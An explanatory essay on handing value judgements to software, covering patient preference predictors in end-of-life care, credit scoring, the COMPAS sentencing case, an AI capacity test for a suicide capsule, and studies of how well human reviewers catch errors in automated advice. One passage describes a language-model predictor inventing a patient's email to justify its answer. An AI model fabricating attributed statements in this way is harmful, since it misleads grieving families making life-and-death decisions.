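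Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know what a patient would want even if nobody knows exactly why. They add that families' low accuracy in predicting patients' choices suggests that families often don't understand the patient's reasons either. No surrogate can offer the certainty about a patient's wishes that other critics want, and doctors rarely have certainty about anything.

This is a good answer as long as the model has predicted the exact choice the family faces. When the situation is new, the patient's reasons become important. If the teacher feared spending years on a ventilator, his daughter couldn't infer much from his refusal about whether he would accept a two-week trial with a fair chance of recovery. She could infer more if he objected to machines on principle. She might learn which reason he had from a sentence in an old email, but she couldn't learn it from a probability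 alone.

Preferences also change. Critics of the personalised predictor point out that people are poor judges of what they will want in future, and that a model built on past data can't anticipate a religious conversion or the effect of a grandchild's birth. Earp and colleagues answer that a surrogate's memory is also a record of the past, and that a predictor could include data from the last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. Recent data would help with changes that left a written trace. If the stroke itself changed what the teacher wants, no earlier message can reveal it. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should still ask incapacitated patients what they want now, as far as they can express it.

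Data quality is another concern, since people often present a flattering version of themselves on social media. One reply is that people also polish their answers in formal planning, for example by stressing family or religion over personal freedom. That is probably true, but a person completing a directive at least knows they are answering a medical question, whereas the teacher did not expect his joke to a friend to be used in deciding whether he lived.

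### When the family disagrees with the machine

Suppose the teacher's daughter thinks he would want to continue treatment, and the predictor gives a 70% chance that he would refuse it. Critics such as Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families will find it hard to resist a number that looks like the answer to a painful question. Others expect surrogates to feel they have to prove the predictor wrong.

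Disagreement between a surrogate and the predictor should count for little. Suppose surrogates are right 68% of the time, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on about 57% of yes-or-no decisions, and the shared answer would be right 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the predictor would be right 52% of the time and the surrogate 48%. A daughter who always deferred to the predictor would hardly improve her chances of choosing what the patient would have chosen. In practice, both probably err on the same difficult cases, so their shared answer would be right less than 83% of the time.

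Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional unless the patient had asked for it, offer families counselling about what it can do, and leave responsibility for the decision with people. They also think that a disagreement between the predictor and a surrogate could reveal that the surrogate is following their own wishes or financial interests. But the two are so close in accuracy that a disagreement is almost no evidence of the surrogate's motives, and doctors shouldn't treat it as a warning sign.

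An anonymous reviewer, whose comment Earp and colleagues print in a footnote, objected that even an optional predictor could put pressure on surrogates, especially if hospital staff become upset when families depart from it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small, closely monitored trials to measure how strongly surrogates feel obliged to defer. In a study that Earp and colleagues cite, German anaesthetists and internists worried that the software couldn't provide reasons for its predictions or take account of individual circumstances, though they also expected it to save time and reduce bias.

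The case for a predictor is stronger when a patient has no family or friends to ask. Six of the 15 people in the Singapore workshops couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, and for such patients the alternative may be a doctor or public guardian who has never met them. Even a mediocre prediction could help in that situation. But these patients also have nobody who would notice if the prediction were absurd, so hospitals would need an independent person to check it.

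### Statements the patient never made

A language model can produce a convincing reason that has no basis in the patient's life. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing an email of 6 June 1990, in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. They say people could weigh this reason against everything else they know about John. But a model could also invent such an email, and a grieving family might well believe it was real.

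Marchegiani argues that imitating the patient's voice makes the problem worse, because a family can't tell whether an answer is something the patient believed or a guess in the patient's style. Fine-tuning also removes the context of a remark, such as whether it was a joke, who heard it and when the patient said it.

Human judgement can protect the family only if they can open the original email. A personalised predictor would therefore need something like Marchegiani's retriever, with a link from every statement attributed to the patient to a stored document, and a plain notice when it found nothing relevant. It should probably also describe the patient in the third person, because "He wrote in 2016 that..." is easier to question than an answer in his own voice.

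### Drafting a directive while the patient can correct it

Some critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Mertes, for example, argues that directives are a simpler tool that would do the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have produced few directives and little evidence of benefit, so other methods are worth trying.

Both sides could accept a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style, which Earp and colleagues welcome. A predictor could draft a person's directive while they are still well, and the person could then correct and approve it. This avoids the central problem with testing, because the only person who knows the right answer can still give it. If the teacher had seen a draft in which he refused ventilation, he could have crossed that out or added that he would accept two weeks of it. The draft could still steer people toward wishes they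 wouldn't otherwise have had, and it wouldn't help those who never open it.

Projects in Singapore are moving in roughly this direction. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from a series of scenarios, shows which values each suggestion is based on and points out inconsistencies. The developers cite the 86.7% agreement from the workshops and are now extending the workshop prototype as a proof of concept, partly for older people who live alone. Earp and colleagues had not completed a detailed prototype of their own design when their reply appeared in 2026.

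In Seattle, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad has planned a pilot of an AI surrogate, but by late 2026 there was no public sign that it had begun. UW Bothell's *creating digital familial bonds after life* (2025) lists him as a research fellow in the surgery department of Harborview Medical Center. His paper *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a surrogate with an empathetic tone could unintentionally sway a family, and calls for studies of fairness in real decisions about resuscitation.

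Ahmad also argues that the usual fairness measures are too narrow for this purpose. A predictor could be equally accurate for two communities and still serve one badly, for instance if its members expect the family to decide together and the software reports only an individual's wish. He recommends using AI surrogates as "reflective companions" that help patients and families explore their values before a crisis, while the patient can still take part.

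## Which value judgements may be left to a machine

A model might estimate a 70% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator. Whether 70% is enough to act on is a value judgement, because it depends on how much worse it is to stop treatment the patient wanted than to continue treatment he didn't. Developers of medical and lending software settle many such questions while they build it.

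### Three choices in the design

Developers begin by choosing what the model predicts. A lender usually predicts default, but it could predict profit instead, and the two can rank applicants in opposite order. For example, one applicant has a 2% risk of default but would otherwise repay within weeks, earning the lender only 1% of the loan. Another has a 10% risk but would earn the lender 8% if they repaid. If a default costs 60% of the loan, the lender loses about 0.2% on average on the safe applicant and gains 1.2% on the risky one. Neither a default model nor a profit model predicts whether the loan would leave the borrower better off.

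Hospitals make the same kind of choice when they decide what a model should predict. The Pennsylvania cancer clinics' model predicts death within 180 days, while Mayo Clinic's tool predicts a need for palliative care. A patient in severe pain with years to live would rank low on the Pennsylvania list and high on Mayo's.

Developers also decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives the example of a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging every applicant correctly. Its system rejects risky borrowers even if it also turns away some safe ones, and the bank's numerical cut-off reflects that preference.

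In end-of-life care, an accuracy score can hide a value judgement about which mistakes are worse. For example, two models might predict whether 100 incapacitated patients would want to continue treatment. Model X makes 30 mistakes, of which 5 would stop treatment the patient wanted and 25 would continue treatment the patient would have refused. Model Y makes 25, with 15 wrongful stops and 10 wrongful continuations. Y is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if a wrongful stop is less than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful continuation. A hospital that picks Y for its accuracy makes that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

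Every model also leaves things out. A credit file records a missed payment, but usually not that the applicant was in hospital that month. A dying patient who would otherwise refuse a ventilator may want to stay on one until her son arrives from abroad, but a model built on diagnoses and blood tests can't take that into account. Some omissions are deliberate and right, such as excluding race from credit scoring, but someone still has to decide which facts shouldn't count.

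An auditor can find these choices in a fixed formula. A general language model that answers "should we approve this loan?" applies some weighting of wrong approvals against wrong refusals that nobody at the bank chose. In the 2024 mortgage audit, two of the eight models approved nearly everyone, which amounts to a very lenient cut-off. A lender that relies on the model's answer has left a value judgement to a machine. It can avoid this fairly easily by using the model only to extract facts and setting the cut-off itself.

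### Settled standards and hard choices

One proposal is to delegate decisions where a settled standard exists, but not where the options are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures all the values at stake. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, bases this proposal on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Kozlovski rejects drawing the line at high stakes, because people already let software trade stocks, determine loan eligibility and drive cars. Kozlovski also rejects drawing it at personal decisions, because if there were a correct answer about which job suits someone, it would be absurd to ignore it just because it was about them.

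Kozlovski's own test uses a choice between working as an accountant and as a musician. Accountancy offers more security and music more pleasure, and neither job seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accountancy the better choice. It doesn't, so the jobs aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". More analysis won't find the right answer because there isn't one, so the person has to commit to one kind of life. Kozlovski argues that people who hand this commitment to software give up the power to shape who they are.

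A loan seems to pass the test for delegation. The bank measures loans only in money, so it is indifferent about an applicant exactly at the cut-off, and a slightly higher margin tips the decision. A patient choosing between three weeks at home and perhaps four months in intensive care is more like the musician, because adding a week to the four months wouldn't obviously settle the choice.

But the loan passes only because the bank counts nothing but money. If it also counted an applicant's need for a car to get to work, it would have to set the cut-off by comparing values that have no common scale. Kozlovski's distinction is therefore more useful for dividing up the stages of a decision, so that people can choose the cut-off and software can apply it, than for sorting whole decisions.

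The $500 test isn't conclusive, though. Someone may be unmoved by the extra money because they don't know which job is better, in which case more information, possibly from software, would help. The argument is also hard to apply to an unconscious patient, who can't commit to anything now. A model might find evidence of a decision he made years ago, but if he never made one, there may be no fact for the model to predict, and a figure of 64% would only describe what other people chose.

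### One case or many

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether a machine should take risks as its individual user would, or as a designer or regulator responsible for many cases would. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue anyway, accepting a lower average in return for a more certain result. She thinks this risk aversion is neither irrational nor immoral.

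A designer who sets one rule for 100 such rescues would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue. Always gambling would save 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%. The caution that seemed reasonable in one case would almost certainly save fewer people in total, so she concludes that the designer should maximise the average number of people saved.

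How strong this argument is depends on the odds, as the exact figures for 100 independent rescues show.

| Chance of saving three people | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 0.04% |
| 40% | 120 | 9% |
| 34% | 102 | 46% |

At 34%, a designer with 100 cases can have almost no confidence that gambling will do better. Even over 10,000 cases, gambling would have about an 8% chance of doing worse.

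The standard credit cut-off reflects the designer's view. At the margin and loss used earlier, a €10,000 loan with an 11% default risk gains only €52 on average but loses €6,000 if the borrower defaults. A private person might sensibly refuse to make one such loan, but a bank that makes 10,000 of them has less than a 1% chance of losing money overall if the defaults are independent. Defaults aren't independent in a recession, and if the default rate doubled to 22%, the bank would lose about €7 million. Thoma assumes independence in her examples, but a flaw in the model would break that assumption just as a recession does, because it would affect every case at once.

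The individual view has a stronger claim in medicine. Suppose a patient can expect one more year without an operation, while the operation offers an even chance of three years or immediate death. A hospital that operated on 100 such patients would add about 50 years of life. But each patient has only one life to risk, and unlike the accident victims, a conscious patient can choose. A hospital that maximised the average would override a choice that belongs to the patient. The many-case view fits better when software only prompts a conversation about care, since patients remain free to decide afterwards.

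Thoma argues that if machines copy the caution of individual users, designers knowingly accept worse results in total, but if machines follow the designer's view, companies and governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves. She also points out that the usual practice of programming agents to maximise an average already favours the designer's view, often without anyone acknowledging it. In lending, her contrast between user and designer leaves out the applicant, because the software acts for either the loan officer or the bank.

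### Decisions that someone owes to another person

Susienka argues that some decisions should stay with people even if software would always reach the same answer as human experts. Her main examples are doctors and judges, who already have duties to the person in front of them. A doctor who merely passes on a program's output has not taken responsibility for applying it to the patient. She calls taking that responsibility "bearing the moral weight" and thinks a patient or defendant deserves it as a matter of respect. In her view, software can't take that responsibility because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

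She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should determine which ones. One of her examples is the refusal of insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment. She doubts that having a person sign off on the software's output is enough, since that person may rarely disagree with it.

Her argument is strongest where there is a real relationship, as at a bedside. An online lender that has never met an applicant owes them fair treatment, but hardly care in the same sense. She also overstates her case when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who has never seen a patient's illness learns a great deal from how similar patients fared.

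Delegation is harder to reject if the software is more accurate than the person. If doctors made the wrong decision for 10 patients in 100 and software for 6, insisting on the doctor's judgement would mean a wrong decision for four more patients in every 100. Susienka accepts that delegation might sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine. Her argument therefore gives a moral reason against delegation, but does not show that this reason always outweighs the benefit. A hospital could avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and human judgement by letting doctors use the software's prediction while requiring them to make the decision and explain it themselves.

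The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, a broader subject than the duties of doctors and judges. Pope Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier papal letter on the conditions of workers.

### The case for delegation

The alternative to software is often a tired, prejudiced or absent person, an argument that Kozlovski and Susienka both acknowledge. In US mortgage lending, racial gaps in access to loans were smaller with automated underwriting than with human discretion. In end-of-life care, the experts who reviewed deaths after cardiac arrest often disagreed about whether a patient had had any real chance of recovery, so treatment could easily depend on which doctor was on duty.

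Software can also help people who would otherwise wait or go without. It lets a lender assess a small loan that wouldn't be worth an employee's time, and it can help patients who have no relative or friend to speak for them.

But consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse fewer than 1% of those applicants. If they all rely on the same score, the figure is 20%. Applicants turned down because of one loan officer's unusual value judgement can try another lender, but that doesn't help if the judgement is built into a score that most lenders use.

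People's willingness to delegate isn't good evidence that they should. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two online experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children, or they could pass the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. In the first experiment, mostly with students, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in ten. They told participants almost nothing about the AI, which was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves.

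| | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second experiment, all participants | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second experiment, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

The second experiment used broader samples from Germany and the United States. Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's moral abilities 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real, compared with 2.63 when it was not. Those who could delegate only to a person rated them 2.47 in both cases.

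Hüholt and Szech suggest that people inflate their opinion of AI so they can hand over responsibility without feeling guilty. The random assignment supports this, but the difference in ratings is small. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, though they had no information to support that belief. Only 4% of those who delegated to a person gave this reason.

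Most participants in every group still decided for themselves, and spending a few minutes choosing a charity is very different from treating patients or approving mortgages. But in the second experiment, delegation rose from 16.8% among people who found the choice very easy to 41% among those who found it very difficult. If professionals behave similarly, they will be most tempted to hand over the decisions that Kozlovski thinks people should make themselves.

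### Risk scores in criminal sentencing

Courts had to consider delegating judgements to machines before most hospitals did. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a lower court's refusal to reconsider the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges. According to Midpage's summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the sentencing court received a report with high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The court mentioned the scores among other factors and denied him probation, which would have let him serve his sentence under supervision outside prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, his right to a fair legal procedure, because the formula was secret, the scores were based on groups of offenders, and Wisconsin hadn't finished testing whether they were accurate there.

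The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that officials must warn judges that the formula is secret, that COMPAS has not been tested in Wisconsin, and that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk. Judges may use a score to decide who can enter a programme instead of prison or to set the terms of probation, but not to lengthen or shorten a sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting sentence length.

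This restriction makes sense because a prediction of reoffending can't replace the whole sentencing judgement. Reoffending is relevant to public safety, but a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was and how much punishment the offender deserves. COMPAS doesn't predict either, and making it more accurate wouldn't change that.

The court's treatment of Loomis himself is less satisfying. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, says that the score wasn't decisive because other independent factors supported it. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and if it does so only in close cases, it is decisive in those cases. A judge can't easily tell afterwards whether a particular case was one of them.

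In a separate opinion, Wisconsin Supreme Court justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a court using such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This is close to what Susienka wants, because it makes the judge take responsibility for the reasons. It would help more if judges wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, because comparing it with the final sentence would show whether the score had changed it.

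### Software that would assess mental capacity

The most extreme proposal concerns the Sarco, a capsule for assisted dying designed by the campaigner Philip Nitschke. Swiss law permits assisted suicide only if the person has the mental capacity to decide. *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI* (Thubron) reports that Nitschke wants an online test with an avatar to replace the psychiatrist who would normally assess this. Passing would unlock the capsule for 24 hours, after which the person would have to retake the test.

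Nobody is known to have died after such a test. The capsule's only use was in September 2024. A Dutch psychiatrist had assessed the woman who died, and Nitschke said the AI part "wasn't working" at the time. Swiss police seized the capsule, arrested the man who had been present and held him for 70 days before ruling out intentional homicide. Antena 3's *A apărut camera de sinucidere bazată pe inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report from January 2026, says Nitschke had recently completed the AI system but describes the avatar test as a plan for future use.

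The test would involve all three design choices. Its developers would have to decide whether capacity means only understanding what death is, or also being free from pressure and from treatable depression that distorts judgement. They would have to weigh wrongly unlocking the capsule against wrongly refusing someone who is competent and suffering, and decide what to leave out. Nitschke is also designing a capsule for couples, where one partner might be pressing the other to agree. An online test may not reveal who else is in the room, whereas a psychiatrist can interview each partner alone.

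Repeated attempts would make errors more likely. If a person without capacity had a 5% chance of passing each assessment and could try again after failing, they would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A psychiatrist would notice someone coming back for a tenth assessment and ask why.

The test's accuracy would also be hard to establish. Developers could compare the avatar's results with psychiatrists' assessments, but after a person has died, no later event can show which assessment was right. The best argument for the test is that some competent people may be unable to find a psychiatrist willing to assess them. But software could help them prepare for an assessment or arrange a remote one without deciding the result.

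### What irreversibility changes

A borrower can appeal a refusal or apply elsewhere, though perhaps too late to buy the same house. A court can release a prisoner early but can't return the years already served. After a death, nobody can correct the decision. Irreversibility therefore makes one error worse than the other, and it is a reason to wait.

Suppose doctors must decide whether to withdraw a ventilator from a patient who can't speak. On some agreed scale, the harm of wrongly stopping is 20 and the harm of wrongly continuing for two more weeks is 1. By the same reasoning as the credit cut-off, they should stop only if the probability that the patient would refuse treatment is above 20/21, or about 95%. A prediction of 70% would be far too low. In those two weeks, he might wake up or a relative might find a letter about his wishes.

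Continuing treatment can also harm the patient, however. If doctors expect to learn nothing more, and the alternative to stopping is years of treatment that he may have dreaded, the harm of wrongly continuing might be 10. The threshold then falls to 20/30, or about 67%, and the same prediction of 70% would support stopping. A rule that software must always favour the reversible option would not account for what a patient goes through during the wait.

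The model's 70% is the same in both versions, and only the values differ. Other people's data can't show how bad this patient would find two more weeks on a ventilator, or two more years. He could have recorded his view in an advance directive. If he didn't, his surrogate and doctors have to make that judgement, and they should do so before they see the prediction, so that they don't choose the values to fit it.

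## What human reviewers catch and miss

Banks, insurers and hospitals often promise that a person will check their software's output. The check improves decisions only if reviewers can disagree with the software and are usually right when they do.

To catch the software's mistakes, a reviewer needs information that the software lacks or has misread. An underwriter who sees only a credit memo can't discover that one of the monthly debts it lists was a single payment toward a sister's rent. The underwriter needs time to open the bank statement and enough knowledge of lending, and of the mistakes this software tends to make, to understand it. The reviewer also needs authority to overrule the result without being punished. Even without punishment, an employer can discourage overruling by rewarding reviewers for the number of files they close.

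### When review adds errors

Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

If the software gets 5% of cases wrong (e), the reviewer corrects 40% of those errors (d) and the reviewer wrongly changes 3% of the correct results (f), then in 1,000 cases the software makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 20 of them. The reviewer also makes 28 or 29 of the 950 correct results wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% without review to 5.85% with it.

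Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the software's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct results that the reviewer wrongly overrules. For software that is wrong 5% of the time, d must be more than 19 times f, and here it is only about 13 times f. With the other two numbers unchanged, review would start to help if the reviewer caught more than 57% of errors, if the reviewer wrongly overruled fewer than 2.1% of correct results, or if the software were wrong more than 7% of the time.

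| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.00% | 2.85% | 5.85% |
| Reviewer catches 60% of errors | 5% | 2.00% | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| Reviewer wrongly overrules 1% | 5% | 3.00% | 0.95% | 3.95% |
| Software is wrong more often | 10% | 6.00% | 2.70% | 8.70% |
| Software is wrong less often | 1% | 0.60% | 2.97% | 3.57% |

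The last row shows that the same reviewer who improves a mediocre system more than triples the error rate of a good one. This is because the good system leaves few errors for the reviewer to catch and many correct results that the reviewer can wrongly overturn.

Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence should outweigh it, which lowers d. They may also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which raises f. Telling staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

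The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If an insurer's doctor reviews only refusals, each error the doctor corrects gives a patient treatment they should have had, while each error the doctor introduces makes the insurer pay for unneeded treatment. In the original example, review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal were more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

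### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The study began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. For the hiring test, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending test, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

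The team used the results to train models that predicted how well each applicant would do. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 received no advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 from a discriminatory one. The model graded each applicant overall and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told participants whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and paid them more if an applicant they chose did well.

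Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones and rated both kinds as equally fair, although they knew which kind they were using.

This cost them money. The table gives the average result for the applicants they chose and for those the model recommended.

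| | No advice | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid, chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums, chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice didn't improve their results. The models' lead may be exaggerated, because the team developed and tested them on the same 528 people. Still, these reviewers were overruling advice that was better than their own judgement, which is an example of a very high f.

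Without advice, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man with an otherwise identical profile, though 51% of the professionals had said they preferred male applicants. Analyzed separately, the bankers showed no significant preference by gender or nationality. When the professionals had advice from a fair model, the overall preference for women disappeared.

The discriminatory models pushed choices toward men, but the final report describes the size of this effect in two ways. Its summary refers to a new bias against women. The detailed analysis describes a preference for women that weakened overall and became a preference for men among male professionals. The safest reading is probably that the advice cancelled the earlier preference for women and reversed it for some people.

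The discriminatory models made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair models had little effect, and German professionals who used them still favoured Germans. The shift against Italians seems to have been larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without a model, but according to a later passage in the same report, the influence was stronger on Germans.

Advice that people mostly disregarded could still shift the balance between men and women because the original preference was only about four percentage points, and a small push in the same direction across thousands of choices is enough to remove it. A reviewer can feel independent and constantly overrule the software, yet still let its bias influence decisions.

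Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory by T. A. Khan that a fair model could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but a biased manager hires a woman only if she looks at least 2 points better. An accurate prediction shows that she is only 1 point better, so she never gets the job. A manager who has to guess might mistakenly think she is 3 points better and hire her. The experiment did not clearly support the theory. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a discriminatory one or none.

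Earlier accounts of the experiment put more weight on people ignoring the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the project, reported that overseers had largely ignored it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper, concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The final report gives more weight to both dangers, and its numbers support that. Someone who read only the earlier accounts might think that biased advice does little harm because reviewers disregard it.

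The experiment is a poor guide to what a well-equipped reviewer could do. The professionals saw only the same facts as the model and got no feedback on their choices. An underwriter who can phone an employer is in a much better position. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the model.

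How much the professionals said they had relied on the advice was not significantly related to how often they followed it. This should worry any bank that uses staff surveys to measure reliance on AI advice.

### Reviewers in German consumer lending

Real reviewers may have information that the software lacks. In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million through 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. They also held a roundtable with people from banks, credit bureaus and consumer groups.

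A bank adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was easily enough to live on until then. The rating system could not represent this and would have treated him as having no income, but a person could see within a minute that he was a reasonable risk.

Züger and colleagues call this special case handling, and they think existing legal accounts of human involvement overlook it. In these cases the software calculates correctly, but the form it works from has no field for the fact that matters. Online applicants often can't add a note to explain, and without an adviser they have to fit their unusual circumstances into the form themselves. A right to ask for review would help them mainly by letting them supply the missing information.

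The same freedom also allows reviewers to act on bad reasons. The adviser described colleagues in the credit department who were reluctant to lend to a business because another customer in its industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender say it would turn down a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. Discretion can therefore raise both d and f, and whether applicants gain overall depends on which rises more.

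The risk analysts who handle yellow cases in the traffic-light system could reassess a file almost independently of the recommendation. Staff competence was less certain, because some employees overestimated what the software could do. An employee who thinks a program with fixed rules has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to question a rule that a manager wrote.

Pay and blame also affect how reviewers behave. Züger and colleagues suggest that staff will probably take more risks if their bonus depends on how much they lend, and be more cautious if it depends on accurate forecasts. Fear of serious consequences for a mistake can make them stick to the software's recommendation. An analyst risks more by approving a loan against the software's advice than by accepting a wrong refusal, because the bank knows who approved a loan that defaults, but nobody finds out that a refusal was wrong.

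These interviews are good evidence of how review works but weak evidence of its effectiveness. The lenders' employees were partly describing the value of their own expertise, and Züger and colleagues didn't measure how often reviewers were right, so nobody could estimate d or f from their study.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments come closer to measuring the harm, because researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw ordinary AI predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from deliberately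 biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

When the clinicians were shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, biased advice still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. The drop was smaller than without these explanations, but the difference could have been chance. On these figures, advice would help on average as long as it was misleading in fewer than about one case in five, although most of the errors would fall on patients over 80.

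Training reviewers to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and advice from a large language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

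The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. Both studies used invented or written-up cases with nothing at stake. Doctors treating real patients might notice more, or less if they are busier.

### Batch denials at Cigna

A reviewer who has no time to examine a claim can't catch errors in it. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described PXDX, a system at the American insurer Cigna that compared the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could sign the denials in batches.

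Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that the job was to click and submit, and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said PXDX sped up payment for common, fairly inexpensive tests and procedures. It also said that no patient was denied care because the review took place after treatment, but a rejected claim could still leave the patient with the bill.

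Part of Cigna's defence is reasonable, since comparing two codes is mechanical and a doctor may have nothing to add. But then the doctor's signature isn't a medical review, and the company shouldn't present it as one. If a claim does need medical judgement, 1.2 seconds isn't enough to read the patient's name and diagnosis, let alone the notes. Doctors can do more when they assess the file, as those in the WISeR pilot in Texas apparently did.

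Insurers can easily record how long each file was open and what share of recommendations the reviewer changed, and a regulator could learn a lot from both figures. Neither proves that a review was good. A reviewer who changes nothing may be working with excellent software, and a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. But an average open time of a second or two proves that the files were not properly reviewed.

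### Designs for better review

An organisation could ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the software's, which should reduce its influence on them. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

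So judging first may raise f as well as d. If it raised d from 40% to 60% but f from 3% to 5%, the error rate in the earlier example would rise from 5.85% to 6.75%. Judging first also takes longer, since the reviewer has to work through every file from scratch. It makes most sense where the reviewer has information of their own, as a doctor who has examined the patient does, and where a wrong result would do serious harm.

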